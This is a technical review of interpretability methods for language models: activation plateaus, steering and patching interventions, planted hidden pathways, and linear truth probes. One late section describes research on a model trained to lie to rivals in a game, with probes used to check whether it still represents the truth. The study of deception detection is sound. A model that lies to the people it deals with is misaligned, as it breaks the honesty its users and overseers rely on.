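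In 2024, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel described plateaus in GPT-2, which are regions where moving an activation changes the output little. In one of several studies that followed that year, Giglemiani and colleagues moved early activations in GPT-2 Small towards other points. These activations had a typical length of about 56. The resulting change at the last layer rose most steeply after they had moved an activation about 21 on average towards another activation from the model, or about 26 towards a random point drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance. Plateaus were also flatter around the model's own activations than around random points.

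*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found that stable regions emerge during training and are absent from randomly initialised models. Their boundaries become sharper with more training and in larger models. A path between the activations for two prompts typically crossed just one boundary, even though hundreds or thousands of feed-forward units switched on or off along the way.

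The choice of comparison direction strongly affects such results. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, pointed out that moving from one activation towards another also removes part of the original activation, which is disruptive in itself. They instead used the difference between two other activations as the direction, and tested this at layer 6 over about 2 million tokens. Directions built from real activations and from covariance-matched random ones then gave nearly the same KL, and both gave a higher KL than directions chosen uniformly at random. The directions used by Giglemiani and colleagues also removed part of the original activation, which may explain part of the gap they found.

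Wes Gurnee found that replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it changed the output far more than a random displacement of the same length. Lee and Heimersheim reproduced this, but when they chose random directions using the covariance of real activations, the KL divergence was generally much closer to the reconstruction's, though the match varied between layers. The original random displacements had a smaller effect because they were mostly along directions to which the model is insensitive. To judge whether a prompt's displacement has an unusually large effect, researchers should likewise compare it with random displacements that have the covariance of real activations.

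### Rotating states towards features

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, studied plateaus in six newer models. Most of their experiments used Gemma-2-9B. The other five models, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, came from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Aya Expanse and Yi 1.5 families. They rotated an early activation towards a chosen direction while keeping its length constant, so a 20-degree rotation displaced it by 35 percent of its length. They measured how far the activation moved at the second-to-last layer, took the median over 30 short prompts, and recorded the angle at which this median crossed a threshold.

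An initial attempt to use one threshold for all directions failed because their sensitivities differed too much. When the response was measured by KL divergence, the most responsive direction was up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive one. Each pair of directions therefore has its own threshold, equal to half the smaller of the two directions' maximum responses.

For each pair, they also rotated the activation towards mixtures of the two directions. They modelled the response as a function of

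Σ wᵢ |projection of the displacement onto direction i|ᵖ,

where the weight wᵢ is the sensitivity to direction i and p is an exponent fitted to the data. If p is 2, the sum is a quadratic form, as in the local approximation, and neither direction has a special status once their different sensitivities are taken into account. If p is greater than 2, the model responds less to a mixture than to either pure direction. The main results, from Gemma-2-9B, were as follows.

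| Type of direction | How it is built | Mean p | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | average difference between prompts that differ in one concept, such as gender | 2.42 | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | one of the autoencoder's most active learned directions | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | an automatic search for the direction with the largest downstream effect | 2.21 | 2.16 |
| Random difference | average difference between unrelated prompts | 2.05 | 2.02 |
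| Principal component | a direction along which activations vary most | 2.03 | 1.97 |
| Random | uniform choice among all directions | 2.03 | 2.02 |

The first three types are candidate features, meaning directions that a model uses to represent concepts. The result for contrastive directions held in all six models, and also when the response was measured by KL divergence instead of distance. The mean exponents ranged from 2.24 to 2.63 across all the variations tested. For the MELBO directions, the 95 percent confidence interval was 2.01 to 2.42, which barely excludes 2.

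These exponents correspond to a small effect. If two directions are equally sensitive, a shift along an even mixture of them must be 2 to the power (1/2 − 1/p) times as long as a shift along either one before the response crosses the threshold. For p = 2.42, that is 6 percent longer, and the difference approaches 41 percent as p increases. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true exponents are higher, because their directions only approximate the model's real features. In an artificial network whose features they knew, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 along the true features and fell towards 2 as they rotated the directions away from them.

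They interpret the results as error correction. A model that represents more features than it has dimensions must store them in overlapping directions, so it has to respond to individual features and suppress the interference between them. A quadratic form can't do this for every feature, because it has at most as many independent sensitive directions as the activation has coordinates. They acknowledge that plateaus could have other causes, such as a general robustness learned in training. In preliminary experiments, a search for directions with high exponents also found some that didn't behave like features, so a high exponent is not enough to identify a feature.

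### Thousands of dimensions or about four

In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) compared interventions on very different numbers of dimensions. Guda separated the unembedding direction of the predicted token from each activation, then divided the rest into about four directions along which prompts differed most, a further group of about ten, and a remainder of thousands of dimensions. Guda intervened at one depth, about an eighth of the way through each of ten instruction-tuned models, on 224 prompts with short fixed answers.

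| Intervention | Mean KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| Halve the remainder | 0.047 |
| Rotate the activation at random within the four or so main directions | 0.052 |
| Scramble the remainder, keeping its length | 2.8 |

Halving the activation's components in thousands of dimensions therefore had about the same effect as scrambling its components in four. Those thousands of dimensions make up most of the activation, so halving them is close to shortening the whole activation, and normalisation removes much of that change. Later layers also reversed much of the change to the four main directions. Scrambling turned that part of the activation by about 102 degrees on average, but by the second-to-last layer it was within 2 degrees of its original direction in the seven models without mixture-of-experts layers.

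Scrambling the remainder had 60 times the effect of halving it, but also moved it farther. Guda takes the difference in effect as evidence that direction matters more than length. Halving a vector moves it by half its length, while scrambling it at random makes it roughly perpendicular to the original, which moves it by about 1.4 times its length. Scrambling therefore moves the vector 2.8 times as far, so a quadratic response would produce about 8 times the KL even if direction made no difference. That leaves a factor of about 7 for direction and for departures from the quadratic approximation.

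### Nearly identical outputs from unrelated representations

Two models can have dissimilar representations even if the KL between their outputs is small for every input. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved this in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* for models that, like language models, compute logits as dot products between a final state and a vector for each token. For any positive KL, there are two such models whose KL is no larger than that but whose final states are not related by any linear transformation.

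A case with four tokens and two coordinates shows how the proof works. In the first model, the token vectors have length ρ and point right, up, left and down. Each of the four inputs has a state of length 1 that points towards its correct token. The second model swaps the vectors of the "up" and "left" tokens, along with the states of the two corresponding inputs. Each state still points towards its correct token, so both models predict the same token with the same probability for each input. They differ only in how they divide the remaining probability among the wrong tokens.

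As ρ grows, both models become more certain, and the probability of the wrong tokens shrinks towards zero. KL shrinks with it, but the states do not change.

| ρ | KL (nats) | Distance between logits | CKA between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.033 | 7.1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 14.1 | 0.5 |

No linear transformation maps one set of states to the other, because the first and third inputs have opposite states in the first model but perpendicular ones in the second. As with change B, a CKA of 0.5 is the lowest possible score for these four points.

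The theorem depends on the KL being small but not zero. If two models give exactly the same probabilities, and their states and token vectors span all the coordinates, their states must be related by an invertible linear transformation. Nielsen and colleagues found a similar pattern in practice. Some image classifiers had quite different representations even though they performed about equally well and assigned high probability to the same labels.

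The distance between logits in the table grows as KL falls, because it gives unlikely tokens the same weight as likely ones. In a follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, proved that a small enough logit distance does guarantee similar representations up to a linear transformation. KL gives a guarantee only if every token's probability is above some minimum τ. In that case,

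squared logit distance ≤ (4 (ln τ)² / τ) × KL.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor multiplying KL is at least 23 million. The guarantee therefore has little practical use for language models.

### Two runs of one model

The theorem does not apply directly to two runs of one model, because its proof gives the second model different token vectors, whereas both runs use the same ones. If the two runs give exactly the same probabilities, the difference between any two logits is the same in both. The displacement of the final state must then be perpendicular to every difference between two token vectors. If those differences span the whole state space, the displacement is zero, so the final states are identical rather than just related by a linear transformation.

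A model's final state can move a long way while its output probabilities barely change, if it moves in directions that mainly affect very unlikely tokens. A researcher can detect this movement by comparing the logits, even when the KL divergence is tiny.

Activations at earlier layers can differ even when the next-token probabilities are identical. Later layers may cancel a displacement, as they did for the four main directions in Guda's experiment, or the last normalisation may remove it. The displacement may also affect only later tokens, which use the activation through attention. Each later position has its own matrix G, so a direction with no effect on the next token can have a large effect on the tenth. For a fixed text, the total KL over all positions is approximately ½ δᵀ(ΣG)δ, where ΣG is the sum of the matrices for all positions.

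Guda looked for such delayed effects by scrambling different parts of the activation at every step while the models generated open-ended text. The intervention was about 70 percent of the way through each model, which left fewer layers to correct the change. Scrambling the main directions usually changed the first word. Scrambling the next group of directions made the text diverge from the baseline about 4.5 tokens later on average, and the divergence came later in all ten models.

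The delay is consistent with directions that affect only later tokens, but a simpler possible cause is a weak effect at every step. The models always chose their most likely token, so the text changed only when the intervention altered which token ranked first, and a weak effect would often take several tokens to do that. Measuring KL at each position on a fixed text would help distinguish the two explanations, because a weak effect at every step would produce a nonzero KL at the first token.

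## How far a state lies from those the model normally visits

Displacement, CKA and KL divergence compare a changed run with its baseline, so they don't show whether ordinary text could have produced the changed state. A prompt on a new topic may move an activation a long way, but the model still reaches the new state by reading text. A steering vector may move the activation only slightly and leave it in a state that no text would produce. This matters when studying how a model normally works, because such a state may trigger computation that never occurs otherwise.

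*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random vector to one prompt's activations has zero probability of producing exactly an activation from any other prompt. This is because the possible texts are countable, so their activations form a countable set of points in a continuous space. The paper extends the result to steering vectors built from the average difference between two sets of prompts. The theorem holds however short the added vector is, so it doesn't show that steered states are far from ordinary ones, which would require measuring a distance.

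### Three distances

The researcher first collects a reference set of activations from ordinary text, at the same layer and usually at the same kind of position. Mahalanobis distance then measures how far a state h′ lies from the average of that set, in units that allow for the set's spread in each direction:

squared Mahalanobis distance = (h′ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h′ − μ),

where μ is the average and Σ the covariance matrix. *AP-OOD* (2026), which develops a method for detecting unusual inputs, splits this distance into a sum over directions. Along each principal component, the contribution is the squared deviation from the average divided by the variance. A small deviation therefore counts for a lot in a direction where ordinary states hardly vary.

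Nearest-neighbour distance is the ordinary distance from h′ to the closest state in the reference set. To compute the local principal-component residual, the researcher takes the reference states around that closest state, finds the directions that account for 95 percent of their variance, and measures how far h′ lies outside those directions.

Suppose the reference set consists of eight states, (±15, ±1) and (±5, ±1). Their average is (0, 0), and their variance is 125 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. The baseline state is (−5, 1). A prompt moves it to (14, 1), and an edit moves it to (−5, 5). The local residual counts only movement along the second coordinate, because the six nearest reference states vary almost entirely along the first.

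| Change | Displacement | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | Local residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 19 | 1.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Edit | 4 | 5.0 | 4 | 4 |

The edit is about a fifth as long as the prompt's displacement, but its result is more abnormal by all three measures.

In the small example with changes A and B, the four baseline states can serve as the reference set. Change A raises the mean Mahalanobis distance from 1.4 to 3.2 and puts the states an average of 2 from their nearest neighbours in that set. Change B swaps two ordinary states, so every state remains in the reference set and none of the distances changes, even though two states now belong to the wrong inputs. The local residual is zero for both changes. It doesn't detect A because the four baseline states vary equally in both directions, which leaves no direction for measuring a departure.

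Mahalanobis distance can fail when the ordinary states form a curve. If they lie on a circle, their average is at the centre, so the centre has a distance of 0 even though no ordinary state is near it. Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this mistake. Curvature also affects steering. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) steers a model's answers to questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering in a straight line between activations gave outputs far from the natural ones. The outputs were much closer to natural when steering followed a curved surface fitted to the activations.

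Averaging over tokens can also hide unusual states. *AP-OOD* illustrates this with ordinary and unusual sequences that have the same average state. For instance, a text with token states 1 and −1 has the same average as one with 0 and 0, so no distance calculated from the average can distinguish them.

Whether a state counts as ordinary depends on the reference set. If that set contains only English news, the states for a French poem may look abnormal even though they come from real text. Ordinary states also lie some distance from one another, especially in thousands of dimensions. A researcher should therefore measure how far ordinary states left out of the reference set lie from it, and compare the distances of the changed states with those.

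### How far interventions depart from ordinary states

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for three interventions in Llama models. The first adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation. The second replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a set of directions so that patching an activation only along those directions changes the model's answer in the intended way.

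For each intervention, Grant and colleagues calculated the earth mover's distance between the edited and the natural states, which is the smallest average distance the edited states would have to move to match the natural ones. As a baseline, they calculated the same distance between two sets of natural states. All three interventions produced distances above this baseline. They note that this alone doesn't invalidate the methods or their results.

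When a patch replaces only part of a state, it is hard to keep the result within the range the model normally visits. Suppose the ordinary states fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it lies 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the coordinate axes prevents this. Patching a whole activation avoids the problem at the edited position, because some text produced the inserted state.

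Steering can move a model much farther from its usual states. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compared steering vectors with the natural change in activations when the model switches tasks. The effective vectors were 77 times as large as the median natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as large in a Llama model. Vectors of natural size had very little effect. Inserting the natural target activation at the same layer had less than 2 percent of the effect of patching all the remaining layers. In these two cases, steering did not work by recreating the state that the model normally uses.

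*Why Steering Works* (2026) models the loss of ability under strong steering by assuming that later layers process a state less reliably the farther it is from ordinary states. One remedy is to move the steered state back toward ordinary states, which *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) does with a diffusion model trained on activations.

Later layers may partly correct an abnormal state. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that perturbed and artificial activations move towards the natural region as they pass through the network. Artificial activations that start at the same length as natural ones grow much faster at first, then hardly at all, and finally at close to the natural rate. A distance measured at the edited layer can therefore overstate how abnormal the states are by the end, and it can't show how they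 changed in the layers between.

### Harmless departures and hidden pathways

Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if it makes no difference to the computation under study. It may lie in one of the many directions that have no effect once the next weights are applied, or the model may use only the sign of some quantity, so that a value of 2 has the same effect as a value of 5 even in a state where 2 never normally occurs. They call a departure pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs, and this leads the researcher to a false conclusion.

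One example is a small network with three units that assigns a state to class A if the units' total output is positive. The class A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the class B states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit adds the first two numbers and subtracts the other two. It outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, so it outputs zero for all four states.

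Subtracting the average class B state from the average class A state gives the steering vector (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the class B state (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which the network classifies as class A, as intended. But the whole score comes from the third unit, which no real class A state activates. When the same vector is added to the other class B state, it works through the first unit, which one of the class A states also uses. The same steering vector can therefore work through a natural pathway on one input and a hidden pathway on another.

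A hidden pathway may also have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the edited state leads to class A until a separate input exceeds 0.75, and then the answer switches to a third class. Without the edit, the switch would happen only if that input exceeded 1. An edit that looks safe in one set of prompts may therefore be unsafe in another, and testing every possible context is infeasible.

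Whether a departure from the model's usual states is a problem depends on the researcher's claim. A hidden pathway is a serious objection to the claim that the model normally uses a vector to reach its answer, but not to the weaker claim that the vector can control the answer.

Grant and colleagues also added a penalty to DAS that keeps patched states close to natural states with the same meaning. A small penalty lowered the earth mover's distance, and the patches succeeded as often as before. In 30 training runs on artificial data, differences in distance explained 73 percent of the variance in how well the learned directions worked on new classes. This suggests that keeping departures small is useful, though Grant and colleagues warn that it doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

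### The dispute over subspace patches

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued that patching along a single direction can activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use, instead of revealing one it does. Their example is a network that turns an input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third, so its output is x. The output doesn't depend on the first number, and the second is always zero.

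Suppose a researcher patches from input 5 into input 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0). The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1, or 5. The direction appears to carry the input only because it combines the state's first number, which differs between the two inputs, with its second, which is zero for every input but affects the output when changed.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model completes a sentence with the right name. They used DAS to find a direction inside a feed-forward layer that earlier work had judged unimportant for the task. Patching along this direction lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 46.7 percent on average. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, the reduction fell to 13.5 percent. Patching the whole layer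 raised the logit difference by 8 percent. Patching along a direction in the residual stream lowered it by 141 percent, enough to reverse the preference on average. The reduction was still 128 percent after they removed the corresponding part of that direction, and 124 percent when they patched the whole residual stream.

They expect misleading directions to be common in feed-forward layers between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They found one even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which suggests that the direction doesn't reflect anything the layer has learned.

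Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Their main argument is that a direction everyone agrees is genuine also fails the removal test. In the three-number network, the third number carries the input, yet removing the part of (0, 0, 1) that the output weights map to zero cuts the effect of the patch by 80 percent, so patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. There is no reason to expect natural variation in activations to avoid directions that later weights map to zero.

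They also think the GPT-2 result is too weak to need explaining. The patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they read as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so one that consistently shifts nearly half of the logit difference is significant even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

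The removal test can't settle the matter by itself, as Wu and colleagues rightly say. The whole-layer patch is better evidence because it inserts an activation that text produced and doesn't move the answer in the intended direction. Makelov and colleagues concede that the layer could contain two real signals that cancel out, but they think this is unlikely to happen in layer after layer. The two groups' measurements largely agree. Wu and colleagues also got about 4 percent in the feed-forward layer, compared with 70 percent in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues recommend running such searches.

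### Hidden pathways with a known answer

Nobody knows in advance which successful interventions on a real model work by a hidden pathway, so Liu and Chen planted the pathways themselves for *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026). They used GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two tasks were choosing a verb that agrees with its subject and choosing "he" or "she".

Each planted unit activates only when a later layer's input, measured along a chosen direction, exceeds the largest value that any test prompt produces. The units therefore stay inactive on all the test prompts and leave the models' answers unchanged. Liu and Chen tested whether each of 1,405,500 interventions depended on these units by switching them off and checking whether the answer reversed. The interventions included full patches, average-difference vectors of various lengths, and directions found by DAS.

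Some pathways were visible, meaning they added new units or drove existing neurons outside their usual range. Others were in-range, meaning they spread their effect over 128 neurons and kept each one within its usual range, so only the combination was unnatural.

Liu and Chen then tested which measures could tell apart interventions that produced the intended answer through a planted pathway and those that produced it genuinely. They scored each measure by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a planted-pathway success above a genuine one (0.5 for guessing). The table shows the range of average scores across models and tasks.

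| Measure | Visible pathways | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Local principal-component residual | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Effect of the abnormal part on other inputs | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Clamping later neurons | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Projecting, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

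Nearest-neighbour distance and the local residual were often worse than guessing at telling wrong-route successes from genuine ones, because the wrong-route successes tended to lie closer to the ordinary states. Liu and Chen suggest this happens because a small edit can change the decision through a planted pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger edit. Their design may contribute, since they set each unit's threshold only 0.05 to 0.8 standard deviations above the largest natural value. Pathways that were harder to reach might leave clearer traces at the edited layer.

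The two distances did better, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.84, when Liu and Chen included failed interventions and used the distances to identify interventions in which a planted pathway supplied most of the decision. A large distance is thus a reasonable sign that an edit may have disturbed the model, but distance is a poor way to choose which successful edits to trust.

This is a problem for tools that rely on distance. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) is a software library for studying reward models, which score answers during a language model's training. It flags patched activations with a large Mahalanobis distance and classes them as pernicious if they also have a large effect. It would not flag a patch that succeeded by the wrong route but stayed close to the ordinary states.

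### Testing the later layers

The fourth measure in the table, from Grant and colleagues, isolates the part of the edited state that lies outside the local principal components, adds it to other natural states, and records the largest change in output. It did better than the other distances on most visible pathways but usually failed on in-range pathways.

In their own test, Liu and Chen examine what happens after the edit. For every later feed-forward neuron, they record the range of values it takes in natural runs that give the same answer. They then repeat the intervention, clamping each neuron to its range layer by layer, and measure how much of the logit difference disappears. If the decision depended on unusual activity, most of the difference should disappear. Measuring only how unusual the later activations were gave 0.57 to 0.94 on visible pathways, so clamping adds information beyond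 that measurement.

The high scores on visible pathways are less impressive than they look, because clamping a newly planted silent unit to its natural value of zero is almost the same as switching it off. The in-range pathways are a harder test, and clamping scored at most 0.70 on them in the three larger models. Projecting the later activations onto nearby natural ones before clamping raised this to between 0.73 and 0.85 in the Pythia models and on verb agreement in Qwen, but no method worked reliably for pronouns in Qwen. The exact scores are also somewhat unstable, since repeating one GPT-2 experiment on different hardware changed some of them by up to 0.21.

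The experiments also support the concern about methods that search for a direction. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with visible planted pathways, 81 to 100 percent of its successes on the pronoun task relied on the planted pathways. On verb agreement in GPT-2, where the natural signal is strong, the share that relied on planted pathways was at most 7 percent. Penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut the share for pronouns in GPT-2 from nearly all to under 5 percent, while the success rate fell only from between 94 and 98 percent to between 87 and 89 percent.

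### How often this happens in unmodified models

Tests on planted pathways show what a test can detect, but they don't measure how often real models contain such pathways. Liu and Chen therefore ran the clamping test on the same four models without planted units, and added the name-completion task for three of them. They counted a success as suspicious if unusual later activity contributed more than a typical natural logit difference. For full patches, average-difference vectors and ordinary DAS, the rate of suspicious successes was at most 0.8 percent in every model and task.

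They then made the search harder by excluding the direction DAS had already found and some of the main components of the activations. In Pythia-6.9B, with one component excluded, DAS still succeeded on 24 to 33 percent of examples, but none of its 2,232 successes was suspicious. This is probably because the genuine signal extends beyond a few directions.

These low rates are good evidence only against visible pathways. In the models with planted units, the same criterion detected 80 to 94 percent of wrong-route successes through visible pathways but at most 2.6 percent of those through in-range pathways. The test also covers only feed-forward neurons at the last token, so it would miss a hidden pathway through attention or another position.

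Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With one or four components excluded, about 30 percent of the restricted search's successes on verb agreement and 12 to 14 percent on pronouns were suspicious. All of the suspicious successes came from edits at the last token and involved normally active neurons that had gone outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call these successes candidates because an unmodified model has no planted pathway to switch off, and because clamping can overstate how much a decision depends on unusual activity if later layers react to the clamp.

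## What a change in probe accuracy shows

To test whether an internal state still contains a particular piece of information, such as whether a statement is true, researchers usually compare a linear probe's accuracy before and after a prompt or edit. The state's distance from ordinary states doesn't show whether the information is still there. The meaning of a fall in accuracy depends on whether the researchers retrained the probe after the change and on what the probe had originally learned to detect.

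### Frozen and refitted probes

To train a truth probe, a researcher collects activations for statements labelled true or false, at one layer and usually at the last token. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, subtract the average training activation from each state and model the probability that the statement is true as

p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w · h)),

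where h is the centred state and w contains one weight for each coordinate. Training chooses the weights that make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The score w · h is the probe's log-odds, so the probe predicts "true" when the score is positive. The states with a score of zero form its boundary.

Probe accuracy has to be measured on statements left out of training. In a space with d coordinates, a linear probe with an adjustable threshold can separate almost any set of d + 1 states, whatever their labels. Gemma 2 2B's states have 2,304 coordinates, so a probe could perfectly fit random labels on 2,305 of them.

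In the frozen test, the researcher trains a probe on baseline activations and applies it to activations from the changed run without retraining. The refitted test uses a new probe trained on activations from the changed run, with the same labels.

In the small example, the frozen probe uses the sign of the second coordinate to classify all four baseline states correctly. After change A, the second coordinate is positive for all four inputs, so the probe labels them all positive and its accuracy falls to 50 percent. After change B, the probe classifies inputs 1 and 2 correctly and inputs 3 and 4 incorrectly, so its accuracy is also 50 percent.

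Refitting the probe distinguishes the two changes. Under A, a new probe with its boundary at 3 instead of 0 reaches 100 percent accuracy. Under B, the positive states are (5, 1) and (3, −1), and the negative states are (5, −1) and (3, 1). Both pairs have their midpoint at (4, 0), so no straight line can separate them, because the midpoint would have to be on both sides of the line. A linear probe can therefore classify at most three of the four states correctly, or 75 percent.

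If the frozen probe fails and the refitted one succeeds, as under A, the information is still linearly readable, but along a different direction or with a different threshold. If both fail, the information is no longer linearly readable, though it may still be there. Under B, multiplying the two centred coordinates gives 1 for both positive states and −1 for both negative ones, so a nonlinear probe could classify all four correctly.

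If both probes succeed while the output changes, the probes detect something other than what changed. This doesn't mean that the model lost the information before the output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a counterexample. Suppose a state encodes a label of 0 or 1, and the logits for the two answers are (0, −2) when the label is 0 and (0, −1) when it is 1. The model always gives the first answer, so it is wrong whenever the label is 1. A probe on the state recovers the label in all of these errors, and so does a probe on the logits, because the second logit still differs between the two labels.

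*Train the Model, Not the Reader*, a 2026 study of training methods meant to make activations easier to explain, reports both information that moved and information that was lost. When training pulled activations towards reconstructions of themselves, even newly trained probes lost accuracy. After continued training alone, the old probes failed, but a linear transformation plus a shift restored their performance in all nine cases. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), the distinction between reasoning and factual recall stayed readable after reinforcement learning, although its direction had turned by about 63 degrees.

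Many results fall between these extremes. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether probes could read which task a prompt had assigned to which name, while a model underwent reinforcement learning on code. Accuracy fell from 86 to 71 percent with the frozen probe and to 79 percent with the refitted one. They warn that the gap between the two accuracies doesn't measure how much of the change was rotation and how much was loss of information.

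A frozen probe can also fail for reasons unrelated to the property. Aleksandrov and colleagues found that even meaningless padding made probes transfer less well. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), removing the sentence numbers from a text lowered the accuracy of frozen probes on networks with random weights from 21–29 percent to 11–12 percent. Removing the numbers also shortened the text, which changed the tokens' positions.

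The change in probe accuracy can differ between positions in the same text. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. At the text's own tokens, the accuracy of probes for the text's authorship changed little. At the position where the answer forms, refitted probes were less accurate after post-training in four of six model families, for at least one set of texts in each.

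### What accuracy hides

Accuracy changes only when a state crosses the boundary. In the example, adding 0.9 to the second coordinate of every state leaves the frozen probe at 100 percent, although inputs 2 and 4 are now only 0.1 from the boundary. Adding either 1.1 or 100 lowers accuracy to 50 percent. Changing the first coordinate does not affect accuracy.

Two other measures use the probe's scores instead of its yes-or-no predictions. AUROC measures how reliably positive states score higher than negative ones. The margin score, which Lampinen and colleagues use, is the probe's score for the correct answer to a question minus its score for the incorrect answer, summed over all questions. Dividing this sum by the number of questions gives the mean margin.

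In the example, inputs 1 and 2 can stand for the correct and incorrect answers to one question, and inputs 3 and 4 for those to another question. Change C is the earlier reflection that reverses the sign of every second coordinate.

| Measure | Baseline | Change A | Change B | Change C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe, accuracy | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Frozen probe, AUROC | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
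| Frozen probe, mean margin | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Best refitted linear probe, accuracy | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% |

Change A raises every score equally, so AUROC and the margin stay the same, and the frozen probe only needs a new threshold. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found a similar shift in scores when they applied truth probes trained on plain text to statements in chat format. The probes still ranked true statements above false ones at layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B (AUROC 0.92) and layer 24 of Qwen 3 8B (AUROC 0.99), but at layers 24 to 30 of the Llama model, the ranking was no better than chance.

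The mean margin can hide differences between questions. Under change B, it is 0 because the margin is 2 for the first question and −2 for the second. The margin also depends on both direction and length, so changes in the two can cancel out. If the difference between the correct and incorrect states turns 60 degrees away from the probe's direction and doubles in length, the margin stays the same.

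In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) separately measured how relevant context changes the direction and length of "truth vectors" in four models. For each statement, they told the model either to support it or to refute it, and subtracted the state before the false completion from the state before the true one. Context generally made the vectors longer. The angle between the vectors with and without context was close to 90 degrees in early layers and smallest in the middle layers, but never zero. Context that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the vectors more than context that agreed with it.

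These angles are weaker evidence about truth than the name suggests. If someone mislabelled a statement, both of its vectors would reverse and the angle between them would stay the same. For a single statement, the angle therefore measures how context changes the difference between supporting and refuting it, whichever is correct.

### What the probe has learned to read

High accuracy on held-out examples from the same dataset doesn't establish which property a probe detects. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were nearly perfect from layer 4 of 32. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they ranked false statements above true ones. A probe that detected whether the city is in the named country, regardless of the "not",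 would give the same results. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game to study this ambiguity. The prompt gives the model a secret value of 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally conversations could be detecting either. With a rival, the two are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the required answer must add up to 1.

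Jayabahu tested a Gemma 2 9B model that had learned through reinforcement learning to lie to rivals every time. At the last layer, probes trained on ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in rival conversations. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth was still linearly readable, and the first probes' failure does not show that the model had stopped representing it. The second set of probes had about twice as many training examples, and they may have been reading a retained copy of the true value, which the prompt stated outright.

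Refitting can create the same ambiguity. Jayabahu tested Llama 3.1 8B with 14 system prompts for the game and refitted a probe on the ally conversations under each one. In rival conversations, a single frozen probe had an AUROC for the truth between 0.875 and 1.000, while the refitted probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. The refitted probes' scores alone would suggest that some prompts reversed the representation. For one prompt, both probes were perfect on held-out ally conversations, but the refitted one scored 0.080 with rivals and the frozen one 0.986.

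The frozen probe is sometimes less informative than a refitted one. When the model had to work out the secret value by comparing two quantities, probes frozen on the original game fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting both results and, where labelled examples exist, training on contexts in which the competing properties differ.

### Control tasks

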